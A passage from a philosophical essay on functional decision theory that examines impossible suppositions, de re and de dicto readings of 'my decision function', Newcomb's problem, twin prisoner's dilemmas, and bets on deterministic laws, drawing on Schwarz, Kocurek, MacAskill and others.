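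Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention the conditioning approach, calling it an "evidential version of FDT" that some functional decision theorists hope to develop. They also think the smoking lesion, the older puzzle that the gene resembles, is badly confused. If everyone in the population reasoned as the agent does, they would all make the same choice, so the choice wouldn't correlate with the lesion. They recommend that philosophers use cases such as the termite letter instead. Conditioning from the start of time handles that case correctly, since the agent's output is then no evidence about termites, and a policy of paying costs her $1,000 whenever the house is clean. The evidential version therefore improves on ordinary EDT, but by FDT's own standard it still gives the wrong answer about the gene in any population where people reason differently and the correlation is real.

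Bentham's Bulldog also considers a repair in which the agent treats her output as evidence only about *other algorithms*, so she ignores genes and lesions. The post's counterexample is an algorithm that checks whether a person has a harmless lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her decision not to smoke is then evidence that the algorithm hasn't damaged her health, so the repaired theory recommends not smoking. Bentham's Bulldog argues that FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are that doesn't depend on how often their outputs agree, and sees no prospect of one.

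An agent can, however, use logical uncertainty to detect a correlation that comes from sharing a computation. The checking algorithm and the agent's function agree only because both respond to the lesion, so if she holds fixed whether she has the lesion, she learns nothing more about the other algorithm from her own output. With a predictor's model, she can hold fixed every line of the program and still be unsure what it will output, and she would still learn about that from her own output. The difficulty is deciding what to hold fixed. The contents of box B are as physical as the lesion, and if she holds those fixed too, she will take both boxes. To know that she should fix the lesion and the model's program but not the contents of the box, she already has to know what depends on what, which is what a graph was meant to record.

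### Are the supposed beliefs still probabilities?

If conditioning fails when the agent knows her output, FDT has to define another way to revise her beliefs under a false supposition, and Schwarz's worry about coherence applies again. If she supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 and stays certain of the rules of addition, she gives a probability of 0 to 6288 + 1048 = 7336, which follows from those rules. (If she weren't even sure whether 0 = 1, Schwarz says, "all bets are off".) The same argument applies to the output of her function if she knows axioms that imply it.

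This matters because of a theorem in James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. The theorem shows that an agent ranks her acts by expected value if her preferences and her beliefs under different suppositions obey certain axioms. Joyce held that evidential and causal theorists agree about this much and disagree only about which kind of supposition an agent should use. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a third answer to that question, one that Joyce's theorem would also support.

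Schwarz objects that FDT violates the theorem's first two conditions, which are that beliefs under a supposition must obey the laws of probability and that an act must be certain under the supposition used to evaluate it. For example, a blackmailer might write only to people she expects to pay. An agent who supposes that her function outputs "refuse" should then think that she probably never gets a letter, and so never refuses anything.

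The second complaint has an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that their preferred version of FDT ranks policies, which specify what to do after every possible observation, so "refuse if a letter comes" can be her policy even if no letter comes. The complaint about probabilities is harder to answer, though Garber's approach helps somewhat. If "the rules entail that the sum is 7336" has its own probability, she can suppose that both it and "the sum is 7336" are false. She is then certain of the rules, certain that the sum is 7337, and coherent by Garber's standard. But the derivation has 1,048 steps, each of which adds one to both sides. She must now suppose that at least one of them fails, and the laws of probability don't determine which.

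Kocurek replied to Schwarz that an agent need not share the classical "not" used in a theorist's laws of probability. An intuitionist, for example, can be less than certain of "*A* or not *A*" in her own sense of "not" without breaking those laws, because "*A* or not *A*" in the theorist's sense still has a probability of 1.

This seems right as a reply to the general worry. A person can suppose something impossible without abandoning the laws of probability, as long as she keeps track of whose words the laws are about. The reply applies less well to FDT. The intuitionist disagrees about "not", but neither "6288 + 1048 = 7337" nor "*d*(*x*) is 'take both'" contains "not", "and" or "or". To apply the reply here, we have to let the agent's "+" or "*d*" change its meaning, or let her "every" change so that the rules of addition no longer cover this sum. In the theorist's language, *d*(*x*) is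 still "take one", with a probability of 1. The agent's beliefs are coherent because, in that language, she hasn't supposed anything false about the function.

Kocurek acknowledges that this theory is incomplete. Coherence doesn't determine which reinterpretation the agent should use. One agent supposes that *d*(*x*) is "take both" and gives a 99% probability to an empty box and 1% to a full one. Another makes the same supposition but keeps the prediction as it was, and gives 1% to an empty box and 99% to a full one. Both sets of probabilities obey every law, but the first agent values taking both boxes at $11,000 and the second at $991,000.

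## Whether the impossible supposition can be avoided

Both agents have to suppose something false about the function *d*. Schwarz asks why they should, when an agent could instead suppose that she is *the kind of agent* who takes both boxes in the problem she faces. If she will take one box, this is false of her, but it could have been true. Many possible agents take both boxes, and Schwarz doesn't see why it would matter if some of them don't follow FDT. If his substitute leads to the same choices, FDT needs no impossible worlds or altered arithmetic.

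### Two readings of "my decision function"

Suppose a slip of paper has "6288 + 1048" written on it, and someone says, "If the sum on this slip were 7337, a calculator would show 7337." If she means the particular sum 6288 + 1048, she is supposing something impossible, because that sum is 7336. But she may mean whatever sum is on the slip. Her supposition is then possible, because someone could have written 1049 instead of 1048, and a working calculator would then show 7337.

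Kocurek finds the same ambiguity in "my decision function". On a fixed (*de re*) reading, the phrase names *d*, the function the agent actually computes, even when she is describing worlds where she computes something else. On a variable (*de dicto*) reading, it names whichever function she has in the world she is describing. If she will take one box, "my decision function outputs 'take both'" is impossible on the fixed reading, because *d*(*x*) has the same value in every possible world. It is possible on the variable reading, because she could have had a different function.

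Yudkowsky and Soares choose the fixed reading deliberately. Their agent asks what would happen if "this very decision process" reached a different conclusion, and they contrast this with asking what would happen if she used a different process. Kocurek thinks the fixed reading rarely suits people. The consequences of a different output from some function *f* matter to a person's choice only if she is certain that she computes *f*, and hardly anyone knows which function her own deliberation computes. An agent who is unsure of her function has to allow for this when she works out her expected payoffs, and the variable reading does so by covering every function she might have.

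The two readings agree only under an assumption that Kocurek calls Counterfactual Robustness. Under this assumption, the agent is certain that she would still compute *d* whatever the output were, both when she supposes a different output for *d* itself and when she supposes one for "the function I have, whichever it is". The supposition is then impossible on either reading, because if she would still compute *d*, her function could output "take both" only if *d* did.

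This assumption holds for few people. Someone who wonders what would have happened if she had decided differently will usually allow that she might have been thinking differently. Kocurek mentions possible exceptions, such as a person who has discovered her decision function through years of therapy or invasive brain scans, and a decision theorist so convinced of one theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. He also thinks the assumption may be more reasonable for artificial agents, which may have access to their own source code and which FDT's developers originally had in mind. Schwarz noticed that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the agent's knowledge that she follows FDT. He guessed that they had a reason, but they don't give one.

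But access to source code doesn't guarantee Counterfactual Robustness. An agent who has read her program knows that she computes *d*, but it doesn't follow that she would still compute *d* if her output were different. Someone who knows that the slip reads 6288 + 1048 can still think that if the sum on it were 7337, somebody would have written another number. It is just as natural to think that if a program had printed something else, its programmer would have written different code. An agent may choose to hold her program fixed when she asks what it should output, but she doesn't have to.

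### Would the prediction change too?

Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a variant of FDT that offers a similar way out. In this variant, an agent whose decision function is *d* goes through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do if she used each of them instead of *d*, and acts as the best one would. The list doesn't include *d*, because *d* is the function that searches it, so she never supposes that *d* has a different output.

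They object that the predictor predicted the output of *d*. If the agent imagines using another function while the predictor still models *d*, her choice and the prediction no longer match. To restore the match, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like the other function. She then needs to know what would follow if *d* behaved differently, which the variant was supposed to avoid.

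Whether this objection succeeds in Newcomb's problem depends on when the agent imagines the replacement happening. Suppose the predictor examines her on Monday and she chooses on Tuesday. Her actual function outputs "take one", and the predictor has foreseen this and filled box B.

| When another function replaces *d* | What the predictor models | Expected payoff if the new function takes one box | Expected payoff if it takes both |
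|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | *d* | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Before Monday | the new function | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that if the replacement happens on Tuesday, the variant recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. But if it happens before Monday, the predictor examines an agent who already has the new function, and models that function. The prediction changes without any change to *d*, and everything in the story could have happened. This predictor is predicting *her*, and models *d* only when *d* is the function she has.

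So the objection doesn't defeat Kocurek's proposal in Newcomb's problem if the agent imagines having had a different function since before the prediction. Kocurek seems to intend this, since he treats the function's output as something like a common cause of her decision and the prediction. But most causal decision theorists would count a world where her function changes on Tuesday as closer to the actual world than one where it changed before Monday, because it matches the actual past for longer. She still needs a reason to prefer the earlier change, though both worlds are at least possible.

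The objection is much stronger when nobody has examined the agent. In the prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins, the agent can suppose that she had a different function for years, but her twin would still have *d*. Whatever *d* outputs, she would then get $1,000 more by defecting. She could instead suppose a difference in whatever made them alike, perhaps a shared upbringing, so that the twin would change too. But Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine two species that independently adopt the same theory of rational choice and so have no shared origin to change. For one species' decision to vary with the other's, either both have to change by coincidence or the function itself has to have a different output.

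In an example from Schwarz, the variable reading seems to give better advice. A woman is deciding whether to have children, and she knows that having them would make her miserable. She would still rather exist in misery than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. On the fixed reading, if FDT recommended having no children, her father would probably have had none and she wouldn't exist, so she should have children. On the variable reading, she supposes only that she herself is the kind of person who doesn't have children. Her father's choice stays the same, so she still exists, and she is happier.

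The variable reading therefore allows an agent to take one box without supposing false mathematics, but it doesn't support everything FDT's defenders want. It brings FDT close to Armstrong's pragmatic version and to older theories that evaluate an agent's dispositions, such as Justin Fisher's and David Gauthier's. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed those older theories. The fixed reading is still needed for agents who match without any causal connection, and there Kocurek has to use his other proposal, that the agent reinterprets her words.

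### Forgetting what one will do

Even an agent who considers only possible situations may know too much to compare her options. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000 in the other box. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who sees the $1 million can infer that she will take only box B. No possible situation in which she takes both boxes is consistent with everything she knows.

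Chris_Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes that the agent forget, or pretend to forget, what she will decide, and with it the fact that she can see a million dollars. That leaves two consistent situations. In one, she sees a full box, takes only that box and gets $1,000,000. In the other, she sees an empty box, takes both and gets $1,000. She prefers the first, so she takes one box.

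In the second situation, the predictor has to predict what this agent would do if she saw a full box, but an agent who would take both boxes could never see a full one. Chris_Leong therefore has the predictor simulate her response to an *input* that represents a full box. A program can respond to such an input even if the situation it describes could never arise.

More generally, Chris_Leong replaces the agent's function *f* with a function *f*′ that outputs the other act, both in the agent and in every process linked to *f*. The predictor's model therefore changes too, as Yudkowsky and Soares require, and the method also works for twins. No function has an impossible output, because *f*′ does output the other act. But someone still has to decide which processes are linked, which is what a graph was supposed to record. *f*′ also has to resemble *f* in ways that Chris_Leong calls "as of yet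 unstated". If it differs from *f* only in the exact case the agent faces, a predictor who has modelled her in slightly different cases will still expect her to take one box.

The proposal works for the choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent forgets that she maximises her payoff, and remembers only that she takes the $5 with some probability *p* and otherwise takes the $10. Every value of *p* is consistent with what she remembers, and *p* = 0 gives her the most money. She can't construct the spurious proof that she should take the $5, because it depends on knowing how she chooses. According to Chris_Leong, the rule "do whatever you prove you won't do" is a trick that lets an agent act as though she had forgotten how she chooses.

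The agent can also forget too much. Suppose that after the transparent boxes, anyone who took one box may choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and anyone who took both may choose between nothing and $10 million. If the agent has forgotten that she prefers more money, taking both boxes could leave her with $1,000 or $10,001,000, and she can't tell which. Chris_Leong proposes comparing policies that each cover all three choices. The best policy is to take both boxes and then the $10 million.

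Chris_Leong suggests that the agent should forget whatever would make the alternatives consistent, and adds that if no amount of forgetting does, there is no decision to make. But there may be several ways to make them consistent. The agent who sees the million could forget that the predictor is perfect but still remember that the box is full. Taking both boxes would then get her $1,001,000, and taking one would get her $1,000,000.

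If the predictor is right only 99% of the time, the agent doesn't need to forget anything, because she could see a full box and still take both. An agent who forgets only what she must would therefore take one box when the predictor is perfect and both when it is very slightly worse. FDT recommends taking one box in both cases. To match FDT, she has to forget what is in the box even when remembering it creates no inconsistency, and she needs a reason to do so. Chris_Leong leaves it to future work to establish when forgetting is possible and how to do it in general.

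### The charge against causal decision theory

Chris_Leong also thinks that CDT relies on inconsistent suppositions. If someone defects in a prisoner's dilemma and wonders what would have happened if she had cooperated, she has to imagine being the kind of person who defects right up to the decision, and then "magically" cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar charge about a CDT agent who takes both boxes, finds box B empty, and says that she would have left with nothing if she had taken only box B. She is imagining that the predictor, which is perfect in their example, made a mistake.

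They argue that such suppositions lead to bad choices, and illustrate this with the Death in Damascus problem. Death's appointment book records where he will collect each person, based on perfect predictions of where they will be. He tells a woman in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo, which would cost her $1,000, and she values survival at $1,000,000. Death will be wherever she goes, so she may as well stay and save the $1,000.

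A CDT agent assumes her choice won't affect where Death goes. The more she expects to stay, the more she wants to flee, and the more she expects to flee, the more she wants to stay. One proposed solution is for her to settle on the probabilities that make both options look equally good. She then assigns a 50.05% probability to Death being in Damascus. Staying seems to be worth 49.95% of $1,000,000, which is $499,500. Fleeing seems to be worth 50.05% of $1,000,000 minus $1,000, which is also $499,500.

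Suppose someone now offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. If she lets it decide, she has a 50% chance of surviving and pays an average of $500 for travel, so using the coin is worth $499,500 before its price. She thinks her situation is already worth at least that much, so she refuses to buy the coin, even though she is certain to die without it.

This is a good argument against CDT's advice, but it doesn't show that a CDT agent supposes anything mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent imagines a different act while holding fixed what her decision function does. Schwarz replies, "Who says that?" He would have thought that when someone who takes both boxes considers taking one, she is considering a situation in which her decision function outputs "take one". He sees no impossible suppositions in Lewis's, Joyce's or Skyrms's versions of CDT,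 and thinks that even Pearl's models probably don't require them.

Schwarz uses the variable reading. In the situation he describes, *d* still outputs "take both", but the agent computes some other function. Yudkowsky and Soares's charge works only if she must still be computing *d*. That assumption is Counterfactual Robustness again, which a CDT agent need not accept. A predictor who never makes mistakes could also have made one. The charge is more serious if the laws of nature guarantee that the prediction is right.

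### Betting on the laws of nature

Laws of nature are deterministic if they and the complete state of the world at one time together settle everything that happens at other times. In a deterministic world, then, the laws and the distant past together entail what an agent does. She can't change either, so CDT seems to require her to hold both fixed. But Schwarz (2014) points out in *Decision-making under determinism* that she can't hold both fixed while supposing that she does something else.

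The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection to CDT. In his case, a scientist has strong evidence for *L*, a deterministic system of laws, and must either endorse or deny it in a paper. She wants only to be right, so she should obviously endorse it.

On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the closest worlds where she acts differently have the same past as ours until shortly before she acts. Then a "small miracle" happens, a minor violation of our laws. In an example from *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Richard Nixon did not press a button on his washing machine, and the miracle that makes him press it might be a single neuron firing. But a world where *L* has been violated is a world where *L* is false, and this affects the scientist's bet:

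| What is actually so | If she endorsed *L* | If she denied *L* |
|---|---|---|
| *L* is true and she endorses it | right | right, because *L* would be false |
| *L* is true and she denies it | wrong, because *L* would be false | wrong |
| *L* is false | almost always wrong | almost always right |

Denying *L* never does worse than endorsing it, and does better in most cases where *L* is false. So under CDT she should deny *L* if she has any doubt about it, even if she is 99.9% sure it is true.

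She could avoid this by keeping the laws and letting the past vary, as the philosopher Cian Dorr proposes. If she had denied *L*, the atoms of the early universe would have been in slightly different positions, and *L* would still have been true. But a bet about the past then raises the same problem. If she had strong evidence that the universe was once in a certain state, she could deny that it was, on the grounds that her denial would have made the claim false.

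Schwarz shows that evidential decision theory (EDT) also fails if the bet is about the laws and the past together. Suppose an agent has excellent evidence for *L* and for *P*, which says that *L* and the state of the early universe entail that she will lower her arm. She affirms both *L* and *P* by lowering her arm, and denies that both are true by raising it. If she raises her arm, *L* and *P* can't both be true, so her denial is certain to be correct. If she lowers it, she is only very probably correct. EDT therefore favours raising her arm, however good her evidence for *L* and *P*, as does any theory that evaluates an act by considering possible situations where the agent performs it.

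### Two ways to keep the laws

Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021) offers two remedies for the bet on *L*, one of which uses impossible worlds. (This is Timothy Luke Williamson, not the Timothy Williamson who defends vacuism.) On this remedy, the closest worlds where the scientist denies *L* have the same past and laws as ours. *L* is still true there, so she denies a truth and loses, as she should. These worlds are impossible because the past and *L* together entail that she endorses *L*.

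They therefore have to reject Nolan's suggestion that every possible world is closer than any impossible one. They also need a rule that, other things being equal, a world is closer the fewer impossibilities it contains. Otherwise, the closest worlds where she denies *L* might be worlds where she also endorses it, and she would still win by endorsing it. Schwarz had suggested a similar solution in 2014, but it bothered him that the outcomes might be contradictory, since he didn't know how an agent should value such outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren assign a value to an impossible world according to which outcomes hold there, and accept that some of what follows from those outcomes doesn't hold there.

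Their other remedy uses only possible worlds and changes what the bet is about. Williamson and Sandgren argue that scientists who debate the laws are debating whether *this* world obeys *L*, not whether some other world would obey it if they acted differently. If the scientist had denied *L*, her world would have contained a small miracle, but it would still have been true that our world obeys *L*, so she would have lost the bet.

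This remedy relies on the same distinction as Kocurek's. Fixing what "my decision function" refers to makes an FDT agent's supposition impossible, but fixing what "the actual world" refers to lets a CDT agent avoid impossible suppositions. She still needs to be uncertain about something that could not have been otherwise. If our world obeys *L*, then it is true in every possible world that *our* world obeys *L*. A scientist who is 99% sure that our world obeys *L* gives a 1% probability to something that, if she is right about *L*, could not have been true. Williamson and Sandgren acknowledge that some accounts of probability don't allow this. An FDT agent who is unsure what *d*(*x*) is also needs an account that does.

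Someone could still insist that the bet is about *L* itself. Williamson and Sandgren reply that such a bet isn't a genuine decision, because which act would win depends on which act she chooses. This seems a lot to concede just to avoid impossible worlds, since a bet on a law of nature sounds perfectly intelligible.

### A bet that the laws forbid her to win

Neither remedy solves another of Ahmed's problems for CDT. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition about the distant past, namely that the state of the world then, together with the actual laws, determines that she will take Bet 2.

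| | Proposition true | Proposition false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Ahmed argues that CDT recommends Bet 1, because Suzie can't affect the distant past and Bet 1 is $9 better whether the proposition is true or false. But if the world is deterministic, taking Bet 1 means that the proposition is false and she loses $1, while taking Bet 2 means that it is true and she wins $1.

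Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, respond that an agent should ignore any outcome that she *knows* would violate the actual laws. Suzie knows that winning Bet 1 or losing Bet 2 would violate them. She would therefore lose $1 on Bet 1 and win $1 on Bet 2, so she takes Bet 2. An agent who believes in determinism but doesn't know which outcomes the laws rule out still considers all of them, as in ordinary CDT.

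An FDT agent can't adopt the same rule for arithmetic. Once she knew that *d*(*x*) was "take one", she would have to ignore every outcome in which it was "take both", so she would have nothing to compare with taking one box.

Causal decision theorists disagree about how to handle these cases. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that Sandgren and Williamson's theory recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* argues that no theory in a very broad class can recommend both betting sensibly on the laws and taking both boxes when the payoffs depend on those same laws. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, argues that a proposition like Suzie's is naturally read as one she can make true or false by her choice, in which case CDT agrees that she should take Bet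 2. He also considers an agent who makes no bet. She likes raising her hand, but she strongly wants the distant past to have been one that, under a certain system of laws, entails that she will lower it. He thinks this looks like Newcomb's problem and leans towards raising the hand. He finds the bet on *L* more troubling, but is tempted to say there is no fact about what the scientist or this agent should do, because the required supposition is undefined.

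### A broken law of nature and a false sum

Even if CDT needs impossible worlds too, FDT's use of them can still be a reason to prefer CDT, because the two theories need different kinds of impossibility. On the usual view, the laws of nature could have been different, so a world where one extra neuron fires in Nixon's brain is possible even though it breaks our laws. Williamson and Sandgren need impossible worlds only because they also insist that *L* has no exceptions there. If they gave that up, they would be back with Lewis's small miracle, which works well for nearly every decision except a bet on the laws.

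On the fixed reading, an FDT agent needs an impossible supposition in every decision, including whether to take an umbrella, because she has no possible world to reason from instead.

A small miracle also happens at a particular time and place, and the ordinary laws determine what follows. If the neuron fires, Nixon's finger moves and the washing machine starts. A false sum has no time or place, so its effects have no starting point. Schwarz makes a similar point about supposing that FDT has a certain output. He thinks philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happened at a particular time, but he knows of no good account of how to suppose something so general, even when it could have been true.

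Williamson and Sandgren also know in advance what their impossible worlds have to keep fixed. Nearly everyone agrees that the scientist can't change the laws by denying them, so an ordering that keeps the laws fixed is easy to defend. But people disagree about whether the prediction in Newcomb's problem should stay fixed when an agent supposes that *d*(*x*) is different.

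## Which worlds functional decision theory should compare

Yudkowsky and Soares have a rule for how far a false supposition should spread. When an FDT agent imagines a different output, they want her to imagine changes in "all and only" the things that subjunctively depend on it. If her function *d* outputs "take one" and she supposes that it outputs "take both", whatever depends on *d* changes to match and everything else stays as it was. They leave open how she works out what depends on *d*, and how well the rule works depends on how well she does that.

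In functional decision theory, two physical systems depend on the same function when both compute it. This definition is easy to apply to a perfect copy of the agent, but harder to apply to a process that is less like the agent.

### From an exact copy to a gene

Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a program identical to her own, which receives the same input *x*. If she supposes that *d*(*x*) is "defect", the copy defects too, since *Cheating Death in Damascus* has all instances of a function vary together. It is hard to imagine otherwise, because if the copy still cooperated while computing *d* correctly, *d* would have two outputs for one input.

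Translating the copy into another programming language changes very little. FDT is about the function a program computes, and two programs can sort a list by different steps and still compute the same function. The translated copy should therefore defect as well, even though it shares hardly a line of code with the agent.

A predictor who uses a different method from the agent's is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that the predictor in Newcomb's problem does not literally compute the agent's function, but they describe her representation of it as a twin inside her mind. Suppose instead that she relies on a rule of thumb, such as that people who talk a lot about long-run payoffs take one box. Her rule is also a function, and a different one if it disagrees with *d* on even one input. The definition then doesn't tell us whether her prediction would change if *d*(*x*) did. Comparing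 her to a slightly faulty calculator doesn't help much, because a faulty calculator is still working on the same sum.

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks most predictors would be like this. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) suggests that the predictor might know how the agent has acted before, might have painted a box green because green is the agent's favourite colour, or might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. MacAskill argues that, on the most natural reading, FDT treats all of these as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. He finds this odd because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her predictions.

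Relatives who reason alike are an intermediate case. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) points out that two people can cooperate on FDT's grounds if they share just the algorithm that makes this decision. They might share it even if they would draw quite different pictures of a demon kitten. This gives an agent many more potential partners but makes them harder to recognise. If two brothers weigh the payoffs in the same way but one sometimes acts out of spite, it is unclear whether their shared reasoning determines what he does.

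The connection can also be partial. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski, who defends FDT, gives the example of a Scot who takes both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If he had taken one box, perhaps those 10% would have too. But a predictor who goes by nationality might still make the same prediction, because a tenth of the country may be too few to change it.

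A gene that merely correlates with taking both boxes should stay fixed because it doesn't compute anything about the agent's decision, which is why conditioning on her output gave the wrong answer about such a gene. MacAskill argues that even this case isn't sharply separate from the others. Suppose a gene inclines people to take one box and also somehow puts money in the box. FDT recommends taking both. Now suppose somebody looks at the gene, infers that its carrier will take one box, and puts the money in. He expects FDT to recommend taking one box here because there is now a predictor, though it seems arbitrary that the extra person should matter. He also imagines making the physical process gradually more like a predictor, and finds it implausible that some tiny change could reverse what the agent should do.

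Defenders have a good answer to the first case. Someone who only reads a gene isn't computing or modelling *d*, so FDT recommends taking both boxes whether or not he is there. Demski replies to the gradual series that every theory that compares expected values has sudden switches, since a tiny change in value can make a different act the best one. This answers the objection to a sudden switch, but we still need to know what quantity is changing along the series. One of the editors of *Cheating Death in Damascus* comments under MacAskill's post that FDT can handle any of these predictors, and that the only difficulty is translating an English description into the dependency graph.

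### The calculator that flips the sign

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign where the ordinary one doesn't and omits it where the ordinary one does. For 6288 + 1048, the first shows 7336 and the second shows −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. But if people there write positive numbers with a minus sign and negative numbers without one, both calculators just add. The circuits are the same on either interpretation, so MacAskill concludes that only the interpretation settles whether the two calculators run the same algorithm.

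This example is a weaker objection to FDT than it seems. If the sum were 7337, the foreign calculator would show −7337 on both interpretations, because its display depends on the sum, whether or not the calculator also reverses the sign. Likewise, a commenter on MacAskill's post imagines a simulation that outputs "une boite" when the agent outputs "one-box". The agent only needs to know which of the simulation's outputs corresponds to each of her own.

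If we allow any translation, far too many things compute *d*. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two acts. We can let yesterday's weather in Paris, whether rain or no rain, stand for whichever act she chooses, and the weather then matches her function perfectly. With ten such choices and one fixed translation, unrelated weather would match all ten only about once in 1,024 tries. But if we can choose a new translation for each day after seeing the results, we can always get a perfect match. The sign rule is less arbitrary because it covers every sum and we can state it before looking at either display. Requiring a simple rule stated in advance would exclude most accidental matches, though we would have to decide how simple it must be.

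A few accidental matches might survive even this test. MacAskill asks us to suppose that a process in the US economy happens to match FDT's algorithm. If the algorithm had a different output, the economy would behave differently too, and this could matter far more than the money in the boxes. He thinks any such effect is clearly irrelevant to the agent's choice. Demski agrees that a successful account must not have this consequence, and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

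Yudkowsky and Soares's alien calculator shows 7336 *because* it adds, whereas wages and prices move for reasons that have nothing to do with *d*. This seems to be why the calculator counts and the economy doesn't. It is a better explanation than calling the economy's match a coincidence, like two calculators both being pink, since the alien calculator has no history in common with ours and still counts. It is less helpful for a shrewd predictor who goes by people's faces, because her hunches come from their expressions but are accurate because their expressions reveal how they think.

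Demski suggests that these suppositions may be subjective, much as many Bayesians think probabilities are, though he grants that less indeterminacy is better. He also thinks we have other reasons to need facts about which computations are taking place, such as to say whether an organism is suffering. This argument will persuade only people who already think suffering depends on computation.

### Answers to other problems

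Even if the agent knows exactly which systems compute *d*, she has to decide how much of *d* itself to change. Schwarz asks whether she may keep its outputs for other problems, and the answer matters even in trivial decisions.

Suppose an umbrella costs $20 and is worth $15 to her, so buying it would lose her $5. Suppose also that her function makes a mistake in an unrelated problem, and that this mistake will cost her $100. If the imagined world in which the function outputs "buy the umbrella" were also one in which it didn't make the mistake, buying would seem to leave her $95 better off.

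The agent could avoid this by choosing her answers to all problems together. She would compare tables that each list an output for every problem she might face. The table with "buy the umbrella" and no mistake is worth $95, and the table with "leave the umbrella" and no mistake is worth $100, so she leaves it. This extends Yudkowsky and Soares's preference for ranking policies rather than acts. It works well if she can choose any table, but a function that follows one general principle may not be able to correct one answer without changing others. She would also need to know which entries in other people's tables change with hers.

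Schwarz's Procreation case depends on this. In it, a woman has children she doesn't want because FDT gives her and her father the same advice. A defender of FDT supposes that a life without children is worth $1,000,000 to her, a life with them is worth $100,000, and her father's choice matches hers with 99% probability. Under FDT, having children is then worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and not having them is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A CDT agent takes her existence for granted, has no children and gets $1,000,000.

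Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this case. The defender replies that the comparison is unfair because the father follows FDT in both versions. If he had followed the same theory as his daughter, a daughter who followed CDT would probably never have been born. That is a reasonable objection to the comparison, but it doesn't explain why a woman who knows that she exists should give up her happiness to make her existence more likely.

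The case also assumes that father and daughter faced "the exact same choice". In real life their choices could hardly have been identical, since he had a different partner and lived at a different time. If *d*'s outputs for all other inputs stay fixed, then supposing that it gives her different advice does not change his choice, and FDT tells her not to have children. But FDT would then also recommend taking both boxes against the predictor who has modelled the agent only with $900 and $1,100 in box A. Holding the other outputs fixed therefore avoids the unwelcome result about the father but loses some results that FDT's defenders want.

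### Is there a fact about an imperfect copy?

All of this assumes there is a correct answer to how far the change spreads. Bentham's Bulldog denies this for any process that isn't an exact copy, and asks whether changing a person's algorithm would also change that of his brother, an almost exact copy of him, or the next version of an AI model. Each computes its own mathematical function, so the question is how one necessary fact would differ if another did. The predictor in Newcomb's problem presumably doesn't run exactly the agent's algorithm either. According to Bentham's Bulldog, there is clearly no fact about what the predictor's algorithm would output in the impossible world where the agent's output was different, so FDT gives no advice even in its central example.

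An obvious reply is that similar algorithms would change together, but this requires a measure of similarity. Bentham's Bulldog says such a measure can't count irrelevant features, such as whether two people make similar jokes, and sees no prospect of one that doesn't rely on how often outputs agree.

This argument goes too far if it covers every relation between two functions. Computability theorists say with confidence that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, because they know how to turn the halting problem into the validity problem. Some predictors have an equally clear relation to *d*. Suppose a predictor runs *d* and then, in a random 1% of cases, reports the opposite. Her function is not *d*, but anyone who accepts that an exact copy's output would change should accept that her predictions would change too, because she gets them from a copy. Another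 predictor might also be right 99% of the time by using a rule of thumb that never mentions *d*, but we have no comparable way to work out what she would have predicted. So I would say that FDT gives no answer only for predictors whose method has no known connection to *d*, rather than for every predictor that isn't a copy.

Bentham's Bulldog adds a paradox. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her up to that moment, and the other player defects. If she cooperates, they run different algorithms, so she should have defected. But if she defects, they run the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates that she doesn't base her choice on the other player's, and asks only which act she has most reason to choose.

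The paradox arises from using the choice being made to judge whether two algorithms are the same. If both players are deterministic, identical beforehand and given the same input, they must choose alike, so one can't cooperate while the other defects. If chance plays a part, they share a process that usually but not always gives the same result, and their eventual choices don't change how much they shared. The question about imperfect copies is more serious.

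### Deriving the twin's choice by translation

A reply to Bentham's Bulldog on a discussion forum tries to show that an agent can connect two programs by proof, without relying on statistics. The agent sits in a red room and her twin sits in a blue one. Her program is in the programming language C. His is in an invented language that is the same except that capital and small letters have swapped roles. The programs have different texts and receive different inputs, so they aren't exact copies. The argument goes as follows:

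1. Suppose that FDT cooperates in the agent's situation. There is then a record of the computation, step by step, that ends in "cooperate".
2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record. Every step is still legitimate, so FDT also cooperates when the agent is in the blue room and the twin is in the red one.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does. The twin's program therefore cooperates too.
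4. The same reasoning shows that if FDT defects, the twin defects.

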